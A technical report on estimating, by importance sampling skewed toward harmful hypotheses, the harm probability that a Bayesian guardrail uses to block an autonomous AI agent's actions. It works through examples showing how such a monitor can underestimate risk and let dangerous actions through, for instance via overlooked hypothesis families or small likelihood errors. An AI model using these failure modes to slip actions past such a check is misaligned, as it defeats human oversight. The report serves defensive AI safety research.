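# Estimating the probability of harm from hypotheses sampled with a deliberate skew toward harm

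## What is being estimated, and why the samples are skewed

A guardrail is a check on an AI system that acts on its own. Before each action, it estimates how likely the action is to cause serious harm, and it blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a set limit. One way to get the estimate is to consider many possible explanations of how the world works and work out what each implies about the action. Explanations under which the action ends in catastrophe are usually rare, so a program that picks explanations at random will seldom find one. Importance sampling, an old statistical remedy, picks the alarming explanations far more often than the evidence warrants, then gives each of them correspondingly less weight. Owen (2018) says in *Monte Carlo* that the technique can make an intractable problem easy when done well, but warns that it can also produce an estimate with infinite variance.

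### Hypotheses and the harm probability

A hypothesis here is a possible description of how the world works that assigns a probability to harm from a given action. Suppose a homeowner finds the lawn wet one morning while the street is dry, and a delivery lorry is waiting to drive across the grass. Exactly one of four hypotheses is true: overnight it rained, the sprinkler ran, a pipe under the lawn burst, or nothing happened. The prior is the probability the homeowner would have given each hypothesis before looking outside. The likelihood is the probability of a wet lawn and a dry street if that hypothesis is true. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood for each hypothesis, then dividing by the total across all four so that the results sum to one, gives the posterior, which is the probability of each hypothesis after the data. The last column shows the probability, under each hypothesis,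 that the lorry breaks through the turf.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Predicted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Sprinkler | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Burst pipe | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Nothing | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The harm probability of the action is the average of the last column, with the posterior as the weighting:

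harm probability = sum over all hypotheses of (posterior × predicted harm)

For the lorry this is 0.15 × 0.02 + 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.041. Nearly three quarters of it comes from the burst pipe, even though a burst pipe is probably not what happened. An observer who considered only the most likely explanation, the sprinkler, would have put the risk at 0.01.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the same calculation to a vote by a committee. Each member holds a different theory that fits the data, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging gives more weight to the votes of members with more plausible theories. The member who is right may be outvoted, so the paper also studies rules that use the highest probability of harm given by any theory that is still plausible.

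The harm probability therefore summarizes what the data and the prior support, and it can be wrong about the world. If the homeowner has never heard of buried pipes, averaging over the hypotheses they do consider will not account for the pipes. A separate error arises when a computer cannot compute the average exactly and has to estimate it from a sample of hypotheses. Importance sampling addresses only this sampling error, so even a perfect estimate would still reflect any error in the posterior.

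### Where the problem comes from

Yoshua Bengio has proposed building a Scientist AI, a system that forms theories to explain its data and answers questions with probabilities, without goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes several uses for it, including as a guardrail for other AIs. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action leads to harm, and the action is blocked if that probability crosses a threshold. The Scientist AI's prior favours short theories. A theory's prior probability halves with each extra bit needed to write it down, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024.

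The lawn needed a table of four rows. Bengio and colleagues themselves use wet grass to explain why the real problem has no such table. Reasoning from rain to wet grass is easy, but reasoning back from wet grass to rain means summing over every kind of weather that could have done it, and over things the question left out, such as whether someone turned on the sprinklers. For theories about the world at large the sum is hopeless. They propose instead to train a neural network to produce hypotheses, and their leading candidate is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet. This is a model whose training teaches it to sample objects in proportion to a reward. With prior times likelihood as the reward, a perfectly trained GFlowNet would draw hypotheses from the posterior, and nobody would have to compute the total that the lawn table divided by. (It builds each hypothesis in steps, which complicates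 the question of how probable a given draw was.)

The exact average can still be computed when there are few enough hypotheses. In a 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues tested several guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which exploded whenever a payout exceeded a limit. A string of ten binary digits, unknown to the player, determined the average payouts, so a computer could check all 1,024 possible strings. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 turns, the guardrail that used the posterior average allowed no explosions when its threshold was low, but many when it was higher. They note that a one-in-ten risk on every turn adds up to a 93 percent chance of an explosion within 25 turns. A guardrail that checks repeated actions therefore needs a low threshold, and a very low one if the harm would be catastrophic. It then has to estimate very small probabilities, which are the hardest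 to estimate by sampling.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), is the latest formal account. Its Predictor is a network trained to approximate the posterior. A companion model, the Explainer, generates small sets of unobserved statements that bear on a question, and the system can average the Predictor's answers over several such sets. The guardrail compares the log-odds of harm if the system acts with the log-odds if it abstains, rather than applying a plain threshold to the probability of harm. The paper leaves to future work the question of how far limited computing power pushes the answers away from the posterior. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, announced the paper in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which lists one-off honest mistakes among the things the safety argument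 does not cover. Underestimating the probability of harm because of an unlucky or badly aimed sample is a mistake of that kind. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero was still building Scientist AI in November 2026, so there is not yet a finished system on which to measure how often this would happen.

### The cost of plain sampling

If the network did sample faithfully from the posterior, the guardrail would draw *n* hypotheses and take the unweighted average of the harm they predict. Suppose the harmful hypotheses hold a share *p* of the posterior and predict harm with certainty, so that *p* is also the probability of harm. Each draw is then harmful with probability *p*, and it takes 1/*p* draws on average to get the first harmful hypothesis.

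At *p* = 0.0001 that is 10,000 draws. If a guardrail could make only 1,000, the plain average could not come close to the right answer. About nine times in ten, the sample would contain no harmful hypothesis (0.9999 to the power 1,000 is 0.905), and the estimate would be zero. Most of the rest of the time it would contain one, and the estimate would be 0.001, ten times too high.

The plain average becomes more accurate only slowly as draws are added. For a single draw, the standard deviation divided by *p*, the probability sought, is √((1 − *p*)/*p*) (*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, 2021). Averaging *n* draws divides this ratio by √*n*. Bringing the standard error down to a tenth of *p* therefore takes roughly 100/*p* draws, which is a million when *p* is one in ten thousand and a hundred million when *p*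 is one in a million. A cleverer analysis would not relax this requirement. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) contains a short argument that if *n* × *p* shrinks towards zero, then for any fixed fraction less than one, the probability that the plain average misses *p* by more than that fraction of *p* approaches one.

This trouble arises when a few hypotheses predict harm and all the others predict none. A small *p* alone does not cause it, because if every hypothesis gave the action the same one-in-ten-thousand chance of harm, a single draw would return the right answer. For a given *p*, plain sampling does worst when every hypothesis predicts either certain harm or no harm. That case is also a plausible description of catastrophic risk, with an action harmless under most hypotheses and disastrous under a few.

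### Skewing the draws and undoing the skew

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio had already proposed sampling hypotheses conditioned on harm, meaning those that fit the data and also predict harm from the action under review. He compared this to the worst-case scenario that comes to mind when someone is about to act and makes them hesitate. A network trained this way would produce a harmful hypothesis at nearly every draw, so there would be little wait for one. He wanted these samples partly for a stricter rule, which rejects an action if a single sufficiently plausible hypothesis predicts major harm, and partly for Monte Carlo estimates (averages over random draws) with confidence intervals.

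The proposal is the distribution from which a program actually draws its hypotheses. When it differs from the posterior, the plain average over the draws no longer estimates the probability of harm. If half the draws are harmful by design, the plain average will be near one half whether the action is dangerous or nearly safe, and the guardrail will block it either way.

The correction is to multiply each draw's predicted harm by an importance weight, which is the posterior probability of the hypothesis divided by its probability under the proposal. Take the lawn again, and let the proposal pick the burst pipe half the time and rain and the sprinkler a quarter of the time each. The weights are 0.05/0.50 = 0.1 for the pipe, 0.15/0.25 = 0.6 for rain and 0.80/0.25 = 3.2 for the sprinkler. The long-run average of weight times predicted harm is

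0.50 × 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 3.2 × 0.01 = 0.030 + 0.003 + 0.008 = 0.041,

the same figure as before. The pipe now comes up ten times as often as the posterior warrants and counts for a tenth as much each time. Nothing in the arithmetic depends on these particular numbers, because the proposal probability in front of each term cancels the one inside the weight. The cancellation does need the proposal to give every hypothesis that contributes to the harm probability some chance of being drawn. It also holds only on average over many draws, and a chance of one in a million satisfies it as well as a chance of one in two.

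### An example with three groups

From here on, this report uses an example small enough to work by hand. An agent proposes one action, and the hypotheses about the world fall into three groups. Ordinary hypotheses hold nearly all the posterior probability and predict no harm. The other two groups predict harm with certainty. The sampler learned to find one of them, the familiar group, during training, but it hardly ever produces hypotheses from the other, the overlooked group. Within each group, the proposal distribution is proportional to the posterior, so every hypothesis has the same importance weight and the group can be treated as a single hypothesis.

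| Group | Posterior mass | Predicted harm | Probability under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.989 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Familiar harmful family | 0.001 | 1 | 0.4999 |
| Overlooked harmful family | 0.010 | 1 | 0.0001 |

The true harm probability is 0.001 + 0.010 = 0.011. The guardrail draws 1,000 hypotheses from the proposal to estimate an action's harm probability, and blocks the action if the estimate is above 0.005.

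The proposal is skewed towards harm, as intended. Half its draws are harmful, compared with about one in ninety under the posterior. But nearly all of the extra harmful draws come from the familiar family, even though the overlooked one has ten times as much posterior mass. A sampler can become this lopsided without anyone making an obvious error. Bengio and colleagues compare training to a search for mountains by someone who can barely see and carries only an altimeter. The searcher learns the height of the ground where they stand and can guess at other peaks from the pattern of those already climbed, but has no guarantee of having found them all. Similarly, the network can keep giving almost no probability to a family of hypotheses that training never reached, however well that family fits the data.

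These masses are far larger than those a check for catastrophes would deal with, to keep the arithmetic easy to read. At this size plain sampling would work, because 1,000 draws from the posterior would include about eleven harmful hypotheses. If the harmful masses and the threshold were all ten thousand times smaller, 1,000 plain draws would almost certainly include none. A guardrail using the true figure of 0.011 would refuse the action, since that is more than twice the threshold. The familiar family alone, at 0.001, would not justify a refusal, so the right decision depends on the family that the proposal draws once in ten thousand times.

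## Computing a weight for each sampled hypothesis

In the three-group example the posterior masses and the proposal probabilities are known, so each weight takes one division.

| Group | Posterior mass | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.989 | 0.5 | 1.978 |
| Familiar harmful family | 0.001 | 0.4999 | 0.0020 |
| Overlooked harmful family | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 100 |

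One draw from the overlooked family has the same weight as 50,000 draws from the familiar one combined. A real guardrail would have to compute each weight from a prior, a likelihood and a proposal probability.

### The parts of a weight

The prior is the easiest part of the weight to compute. The Scientist AI's prior favours short theories, so a computer only has to count the bits in the hypothesis as written. The figure is exact once someone has chosen the language for writing hypotheses.

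Bengio and colleagues (2024) write the likelihood as a product with one factor for each observation. This is exact when a computer can work out the probability that the hypothesis gives each observation. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) calls such a model explicit. It calls a model implicit when its likelihood is intractable, as with a simulator that generates outcomes without giving their probabilities, and notes that implicit models are common in science. Hypotheses about the world at large may often be implicit or involve hidden causes that the computer has to sum over. The likelihood would then be an approximation.

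Prior times likelihood is only proportional to the posterior. Computing the posterior itself requires dividing by the total of prior times likelihood over all hypotheses, which nobody knows. In the lawn example, that total was 0.20. If the program skips the division, the weights for the burst pipe, rain and the sprinkler are 0.02, 0.12 and 0.64 instead of 0.1, 0.6 and 3.2. Every weight is too small by the same factor of five, which cancels if the program later divides by the sum of the weights.

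If the network can build each hypothesis in only one way, the proposal probability is exactly the product of the known probabilities of the network's choices. These must be the probabilities the program actually used to sample. For instance, if the program discards the network's less likely choices at each step, the remaining choices become more likely, and the weight must use their adjusted probabilities. The skew towards harm should enter the weight only through the proposal probability. Even if the network is trained on a reward that includes predicted harm, the numerator of the weight is still the prior times the likelihood.

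### When many paths lead to one hypothesis

A GFlowNet builds each hypothesis in steps, and often several sequences of steps produce the same hypothesis. If a hypothesis consists of ten statements and the network can add them in any order, 3,628,800 sequences produce it. Its proposal probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those sequences. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023) trained a GFlowNet to sample evolutionary trees, and in *PhyloGFN* they describe this sum as intractable for large problems.

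The way round it is to weight the path instead of the hypothesis. This takes a backward policy, which is a rule for dismantling a finished hypothesis one step at a time. The rule gives each path a probability, and the probabilities of all the paths to one hypothesis sum to one. Zhou and colleagues use a simple rule that picks with equal chance among the states that could have come just before. The weight is then

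path weight = prior × likelihood × backward probability of the path ÷ forward probability of the path,

where the forward probability is the network's chance of taking that path. To check that this is right on average, multiply each path's weight by the chance of taking the path, and add up over all the paths to one hypothesis. The forward probabilities cancel, which leaves

prior × likelihood × (sum of the backward probabilities) = prior × likelihood.

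The exact weight gives the same result. Any backward policy works, as long as the network has some chance of taking every path the policy allows.

Suppose the overlooked family is a single hypothesis, and the network can build it along two paths with forward probabilities of 0.00009 and 0.00001. These sum to 0.0001, so the exact weight is still 100. If the backward policy gives each path a probability of one half, the path weights are 0.010 × 0.5 / 0.00009 = 55.6 and 0.010 × 0.5 / 0.00001 = 500. On average, nine in ten draws that reach the hypothesis take the first path, so the average weight is 0.9 × 55.6 + 0.1 × 500 = 100.

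Using the path weight adds variance. The exact weight of this hypothesis is 100 on every draw, while the path weight averages 100 with a standard deviation of 133. A backward policy that split the paths nine to one, as the network does, would make both path weights 100 and remove the extra variance.

A program can estimate the sum over paths by drawing paths from the backward policy and averaging the ratio of forward to backward probability. Zhou and colleagues estimate the probability of a given tree this way, but they do not use the result in their weights. Dividing by this estimate would make the weight too high on average, because the reciprocal of an unbiased estimate is generally biased. In the example, a single path drawn from the backward policy is equally likely to be either of the two paths, so the average weight would be 0.5 × 55.6 + 0.5 × 500 = 278, nearly three times the correct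 value of 100. Including the path that the network actually took removes the bias. Averaging over that path and one more from the backward policy gives a mean weight of 100, with a standard deviation of 94.

Training reduces this variance too. *Reinforced Sequential Monte Carlo for Amortised Sampling* (Choi, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) points out that trajectory balance, a common training objective for GFlowNets, penalises the squared gap between the logarithm of the path weight and a learned constant. If training brought that gap to zero everywhere, the route to a hypothesis would no longer affect its weight, and with predicted harm in the reward, all hypotheses that predict equal harm would have equal weights.

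Some problems allow a design with only one path to each object. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Proposal for Every Margin*, trained a GFlowNet to fill in tables of zeros and ones, row by row, so that each row and column adds up to a given total. They then used it as a proposal and weighted the draws. On 1,190 sets of totals kept out of training, the median effective sample size (the number of equally weighted draws the sample is equivalent to) was 99.8 percent of the number drawn. They had trained the network to match their target, which gave every valid table the same probability. A sampler skewed towards harm departs from its target on purpose, so its effective sample size is likely to be much lower.

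The same experiments show how small errors compound over a long construction. For one group of tables, an older formula-based proposal kept 98.7 percent of its draws at 6 rows and 0.6 percent at 840. Chen and colleagues also warn against using the constant learned with trajectory balance as an estimate of the unknown total, because it is too low as long as the network differs from its target. At the start of one training run, its logarithm would have been 0.9 too low, and dividing by it would have made every weight about 2.5 times too large.

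### Errors that the weights do not correct

Weights can correct for a badly trained proposal because the program can use the probabilities with which it drew the hypotheses. The numerator of each weight determines what the estimate converges to, so weighting cannot correct errors there.

For this reason, the guardrail can't use a trained network's quick approximation to the posterior as the numerator, even though computing the likelihood of all the data for every sampled hypothesis takes much more compute. Suppose the approximation gives the overlooked family a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.010. The family's weight falls from 100 to 1, and the long-run estimate falls from 0.011 to 0.0011, below the threshold of 0.005. Drawing more hypotheses only brings the estimate closer to this wrong figure. If the same network also serves as the proposal, every weight is exactly 1, which looks perfect,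 but the estimate is just the network's uncorrected average.

Much smaller errors can also change the decision. Programs usually work with the logarithm of the weight, which is the log prior plus the log-likelihood of each observation, minus the log proposal probability. An error of *e* in the log-weight multiplies the weight by exp(*e*). For the overlooked family, an error of −0.92 multiplies the weight by 0.40, which is enough to bring the long-run estimate just under the threshold. With 1,000 observations, errors of −0.00092 in each log-likelihood add up to −0.92, and an error of that size means underestimating an observation's probability by less than a tenth of one percent.

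This assumes that all the errors have the same sign. Independent errors that average zero partly cancel. If they have a standard deviation of 0.01 per observation, their total over 1,000 observations has a standard deviation of about 0.32. A constant error of 0.01 per observation adds up to 10, which multiplies the weight by about 22,000. Dividing by the sum of the weights cancels any error that is the same for every hypothesis, so the damaging errors are those that differ between harmful and ordinary hypotheses. An approximation trained mostly on ordinary hypotheses could easily have such errors.

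When there is no explicit likelihood, *Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (2026) trains a model to estimate the ratio of the likelihood to the overall probability of the data, then computes weights from that ratio and clips them. This correction tends to widen the posterior slightly, which the paper describes as the safer direction. For a guardrail, widening is safer only if it adds probability to harmful hypotheses. Any error in the learned ratio also affects the estimated probability of harm.

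### A working example from gravitational-wave astronomy

Astronomers already use explicit weights to correct a learned posterior. When two black holes merge, detectors on Earth record a signal from which astronomers infer the pair's masses, spins, distance and other properties. *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2022) uses a neural network called DINGO, trained on simulated signals. Given a recording, DINGO generates possible sets of properties and the probability density it assigns to each. Each set's weight is its likelihood times its prior, divided by that density. The numerator doesn't depend on the network, because the likelihood comes from a physical model of the signal and the detector noise.

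They analysed 42 mergers with two models of the signal, drawing 100,000 sets of properties each time. The median effective sample size was 10.9 percent of the draws with the faster model and 4.4 percent with the slower one. An analysis typically took less than an hour with the faster model and about ten hours with the slower one. With the slower model, standard methods would have needed several months per merger. For one merger, they compared the results with those of a standard sampler, treating a discrepancy of 0.002 or less as indistinguishable. The largest discrepancy for any property was 0.053 before weighting and 0.0022 after.

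The weights also exposed some failures. On a recording that contained a burst of noise and no signal, the effective sample size fell to about 0.001 percent of the draws, or one draw in 100,000. But Dax and colleagues warn that the estimated total probability of the data will be too low if the proposal misses part of the posterior. They expect DINGO to avoid this because its training heavily penalises leaving out any plausible set of properties. This protection is limited, because a proposal can include a family of hypotheses and still draw from it only once in ten thousand times. Dax and colleagues report that DINGO occasionally gives too little probability to the tails of the posterior, and that small samples then produce underestimates.

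*Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers* (Kofler, Dax and colleagues, 2025) analysed 48 mergers with a single, more flexible network and reached a median efficiency of 4.2 percent, against 1.4 percent for a baseline network. It also reports an error in the numerator of the 2022 study's weights. That study had mishandled a factor in the likelihood that accounts for how the recordings were prepared, which probably lowered its efficiency. Weighting cannot remove such an error, because it treats the likelihood as correct. Comparing the results with those of another program will not reveal the error either if both programs use the same likelihood.

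Su, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation*, deliberately skewed their network, much as one would for a guardrail, by training it on simulations with extra nearby mergers. They then used the intended prior for distance when computing the weights. Their results for two real signals agreed with conventional analyses. Once the network was trained, the two analyses took 38 minutes and 4.4 hours, compared with 177 and 238 hours by the conventional method. Their skew was mild compared with one that makes half the draws harmful, and they could compute the likelihood, which may not be possible for a guardrail.

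## Turning weighted samples into a harm probability

Once every sampled hypothesis has a weight, the guardrail can combine the draws into one number in two ways. Write *h* for the harm that a hypothesis predicts, *w* for its weight, *n* for the number of draws and *p* for the true harm probability. The ordinary estimate is the plain average of weight times predicted harm:

ordinary estimate = (sum of *w* × *h* over the draws) ÷ *n*.

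The self-normalised estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead:

self-normalised estimate = (sum of *w* × *h* over the draws) ÷ (sum of *w* over the draws).

The ordinary estimate needs weights based on the normalised posterior. With the unnormalised weights from the lawn example, the long-run average of weight times harm is 0.0082 instead of 0.041, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 would allow the lorry through. Dividing 0.0082 by the long-run average of the weights, 0.20, gives the correct 0.041. The self-normalised estimate includes this division, so it works even when the total is unknown.

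### When the ordinary estimate applies

The ordinary estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the samples the guardrail might draw is exactly *p*. The proof takes two lines. For a single draw,

average of *w* × *h* = sum of proposal × (posterior ÷ proposal) × *h* = sum of posterior × *h* = *p*,

and the mean of *n* such draws has the same average as one of them.

The proposal can ignore harmless hypotheses here. However, Owen (2025) points out in *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations* that self-normalising requires the proposal to reach every hypothesis with nonzero posterior probability, harmful or not, because they all count in the denominator.

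Self-normalising guarantees an estimate between zero and one, because it takes a weighted average of the predicted harms. The ordinary estimate can exceed one. If the guardrail in the three-group example made only 50 draws and one came from the overlooked family, that draw alone would contribute 100/50 = 2 to the estimate.

A program can also use the ordinary estimate when it can already sample from the distribution of interest. In *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into a sample in many small steps, to imitate a climate simulator. They steered the model towards extreme heat and drought. They could compute how much more likely each step was with the steering than without it, so the weights involved no unknown total. They proved that their estimate of the event's probability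 is unbiased however badly the steering works. They self-normalised only when describing what the event looks like. For events with probabilities from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand, the method was 9 to 1,413 times faster than plain sampling.

A guardrail could take a network trained to sample the posterior, skew it toward harmful hypotheses, and weight each draw by its probability under the original network divided by its probability under the skewed one. The estimate would inherit the original network's errors. Weights based on prior times likelihood avoid those errors, but in practice they must be divided by their sum (self-normalised).

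### The bias from self-normalising

The self-normalised estimate is a ratio of two averages, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. To find the difference, let *A* be the sample average of *w* × *h* and *B* the sample average of *w*. Any constant factor in the weights cancels from *A*/*B*, so assume normalised weights, for which *A* averages *p* and *B* averages 1. The error is

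*A*/*B* − *p* = (*A* − *pB*) / *B*.

The numerator is the sample average of *w*(*h* − *p*), which is zero in the long run. When *B* is close to 1, 1/*B* is roughly 1 − (*B* − 1). Substituting this and averaging leaves minus the average of (*A* − *pB*)(*B* − 1). The draws are independent, so only the products of a draw with itself survive. There are *n* of them, each divided by *n*², which gives

bias ≈ −(1/*n*) × proposal average of *w*²(*h* − *p*).

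The University of Oxford's *Advanced Simulation Methods* lecture notes (2016) prove this for large *n*, provided the weights don't vary too much (among other things, *w*³ × *h* must have a finite average).

One of the two factors of *w* turns the average over the proposal into an average over the posterior. The bias is therefore −1/*n* times the posterior covariance between weight and predicted harm. If every hypothesis predicts either certain harm or none, this becomes

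bias ≈ (*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) × (mean weight of harmless hypotheses − mean weight of harmful ones),

with both means taken under the posterior. Oversampling the harmful hypotheses evenly gives them small weights, so the bias is upward. It turns downward if some harmful hypotheses have weights large enough to pull their mean above that of the harmless ones.

Both cases can arise with the same three groups. If half the draws are harmful and the two harmful families are drawn in proportion to their posterior masses, the harmful weight is 0.011/0.5 = 0.022 and the ordinary weight is 1.978. With 1,000 draws, the bias is then a negligible +0.00002. The actual proposal also makes half its draws harmful, but ten elevenths of the harmful mass has a weight of 100. The mean harmful weight is therefore 90.9, and the formula gives a bias of −0.00097. Averaging the estimate directly over the possible samples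 gives about 0.0101, compared with a true value of 0.011.

The shortfall comes from the samples that include the overlooked family. One draw from that family adds 100 to the sum of weight times harm, which is otherwise about 1, and 100 to the sum of the weights, which is otherwise about 990. The ordinary estimate is then 0.101, while the self-normalised estimate is about 0.093. When no draw comes from the overlooked family, both are about 0.001.

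The self-normalised estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.029, roughly thirty times its bias. This ratio grows with more draws, because the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* and the standard deviation only in proportion to 1/√*n*.

General bounds on the bias are of little use when harm is rare. Cardoso, Samsonov and colleagues (2022), in *BR-SNIS*, quote a bound of 12/*n* times the average squared weight for any quantity between −1 and 1. In the example, this bound is 0.035, three times the probability the guardrail is meant to estimate.

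### Reducing the bias

BR-SNIS (bias-reduced self-normalised importance sampling) reuses the same draws and weights to get a less biased estimate. The program divides its draws into pools and adds one retained hypothesis to each. For each pool, it computes the self-normalised estimate, then picks one member, with probability proportional to its weight, to carry over to the next pool. The final estimate is the average of the pool estimates after discarding the early ones.

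To see why this helps, suppose the retained hypothesis were a draw from the posterior. Hypotheses with high weights would then appear in the pool more often than if the whole pool came from the proposal. Cardoso and colleagues show that the probability of getting a particular pool rises in proportion to the pool's total weight. The self-normalised estimate divides by that same total, so the two cancel and the estimate averages exactly *p*. The first retained hypothesis can come from any distribution, but each selection by weight brings the distribution of the retained hypothesis closer to the posterior.

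Their bound on the bias shrinks with every pool by a factor of

(2ω − 1) / (2ω + *N* − 2),

where *N* is the size of the pool and ω is the largest possible weight divided by the average weight. In the running example ω is 100, so with pools of 100 the factor is 0.67. If the proposal gave the overlooked family a probability of one in a billion, ω would be ten million and the factor would be almost exactly 1. The theorems also need the weights to have some upper limit. Discarding more of the early pools reduces the bias further but increases the variance, so Cardoso and colleagues suggest shuffling the draws, repeating the calculation and averaging the results. This is cheap when generating and weighting the draws is the expensive part.

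Deligiannidis, Jacob and colleagues drop the assumption that the weights have an upper limit in *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis–Hastings with an unbounded weight function* (2024). They remove the bias by running pairs of linked random processes, and give conditions under which this is about as efficient as importance sampling. One of their examples is an unbiased estimate of 1 divided by the unknown total. Multiplying that by an independent, unbiased estimate of the sum of prior × likelihood × harm would give an unbiased estimate of the harm probability.

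These methods address bias, which is the smaller problem for a guardrail. In about nine runs out of ten, the 1,000 draws from the example's proposal include nothing from the overlooked family, and rearranging those draws cannot reveal it. Removing the bias would raise the average estimate from 0.0101 to 0.011, but only by changing the results of the remaining one run in ten.

### How many draws should be harmful

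Bengio suggests sampling hypotheses conditioned on harm, but a guardrail that self-normalises its estimate must also sample other hypotheses. If every sampled hypothesis predicts harm with certainty, *h* is always 1, so the numerator and denominator are the same sum and the estimate is exactly 1, whether the true probability is one half or one in a billion. More samples don't help, because a sample of harmful hypotheses holds no information about how much posterior probability lies elsewhere. The guardrail would therefore refuse every action for which it could generate a hypothesis that predicts certain harm.

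The ordinary estimate is exact, even with a single draw, when the proposal is the harmful posterior, which is the posterior restricted to harmful hypotheses and rescaled to sum to one. This proposal gives each harmful hypothesis its posterior probability divided by the probability of harm, *p*, so every weight equals *p*. Computing that weight would require already knowing *p*, but Owen treats this result as a guide to choosing a proposal, since a proposal close to the harmful posterior gives an error close to zero.

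The table shows the standard deviation of each of the two estimates at different shares of harmful draws, as a percentage of the true value of 0.011. The figures come from large-sample formulas with 1,000 draws. They assume that the proposal follows the posterior within the harmful group and within the ordinary group, unlike the lopsided proposal in the running example.

| Share of draws that are harmful | Ordinary estimate | Self-normalised estimate |
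|---|---|---|
| 1.1% (plain sampling) | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 31% |
| 100% | 0 | always returns 1 |

If *s* is the share of harmful draws, the relative error in the last column is (1 − *p*)/√(*n* × *s* × (1 − *s*)). Too few ordinary draws increase the error as much as too few harmful ones, so a proposal that yields 99 percent harmful draws has about as large an error as plain sampling.

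The error is smallest at *s* = 1/2. In the appendix to *Importance sampling the union of rare events*, Owen, Maximov and Chertkov (2018) show that no other proposal gives a self-normalised estimate a smaller error in large samples. They start from a result in Tim Hesterberg's 1988 thesis that the best proposal for such an estimate is proportional to posterior × |*h* − *p*|. Harmless hypotheses have a total posterior probability of 1 − *p*, and for each of them |*h* − *p*| is *p*. Harmful hypotheses have a total of *p*, and for each of them |*h* − *p*| is 1 − *p*. Both products are *p*(1 − *p*), so each group gets half the draws. The relative error is then 2(1 − *p*)/√*n*, or about 2/√*n* for a rare event.

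The ordinary estimate has no such floor on its relative error. Owen and colleagues used it to estimate the probability of dangerous conditions in a model of the Polish power grid, where they knew the normalised distribution of the random inputs. With 10,000 draws, they estimated a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²³ with a relative error of 0.0024. The floor for a self-normalised estimate would have been 0.02, about eight times as high.

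Still, the floor is low enough for a guardrail. At the floor, 400 draws give a relative error of 10 percent, however small the probability *p*, whereas plain sampling needs about 100/*p* draws. An error of 10 percent would easily separate 0.011 from a threshold of 0.005. The proposal in the running example splits its draws evenly between harmful and harmless hypotheses, which is ideal, but the estimate's standard deviation is 0.029, about forty times the floor of 0.0007. The error is so large because of how the proposal distributes draws within the harmful half. It draws the overlooked family 0.01 percent of the time, while the best proposal would draw it 45 percent of the time.

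*Towards Adaptive Self-Normalized Importance Samplers* (2025) notes that research on adapting proposals almost always overlooks this optimum, and that sampling from the posterior itself can be far from optimal for rare events. The optimum is difficult to aim for partly because the formula for the best proposal contains the unknown *p*.

### Separate samples for the numerator and the denominator

The floor exists because one set of draws has two jobs. The numerator of the self-normalised estimate needs draws from the harmful hypotheses, and the denominator needs draws from the whole posterior. Rainforth, Goliński and colleagues (2020), in *Target–Aware Bayesian Inference*, use a separate proposal for each, calling the method TABI. Each part is then an ordinary estimate, and because each is the estimate of a sum, neither needs a normalised posterior:

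harm probability = (sum of prior × likelihood × harm) ÷ (sum of prior × likelihood).

For the lawn, these sums are 0.0082 and 0.20. The best proposal for the numerator is proportional to prior × likelihood × harm, so it picks the burst pipe with probability 0.006/0.0082 = 0.73. If it does, the estimate of the numerator is 0.006/0.73 = 0.0082. Drawing rain or the sprinkler gives the same figure. The best proposal for the denominator is the posterior, and whichever hypothesis it picks, prior × likelihood divided by its probability is 0.20. Two draws, one from each proposal, are enough to get 0.041 exactly. (Quantities that can be negative need a third proposal.)

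Nobody can construct these perfect proposals without already knowing the two sums. But unlike the best self-normalised proposal, each has a known shape, so a network can learn to match it without knowing *p*. This suits a guardrail that already has one network trained to sample the posterior and another trained to sample harmful hypotheses. Rainforth and colleagues also train networks that take the data as input, extending an approach from *Amortized Monte Carlo Integration* (2019), and show how to make the quantity of interest an input too. A guardrail could use the proposed action as that input, so it wouldn't need a new sampler for each action. In their tests, the trained networks achieved lower errors than the best possible self-normalised estimate.

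They also tried the method with hand-picked proposals on a problem with one unknown number and one observation. Over 100 runs, its squared error was around a hundredth of the lowest that self-normalising could achieve with the same total number of draws. *Target-aware Bayesian inference via generalized thermodynamic integration* (2025) computes the same sums through a series of intermediate distributions, and cautions that the importance-sampling version has near-zero variance only with the optimal proposals.

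When the numerator and denominator are estimated from independent samples, their squared relative errors add up. The best way to divide the draws between them is in proportion to the relative standard deviation of a single draw in each. The estimate is still biased, but always upward, which is the safer direction for a guardrail. As with the path weights, dividing by an independent, noisy estimate makes the result too high on average.

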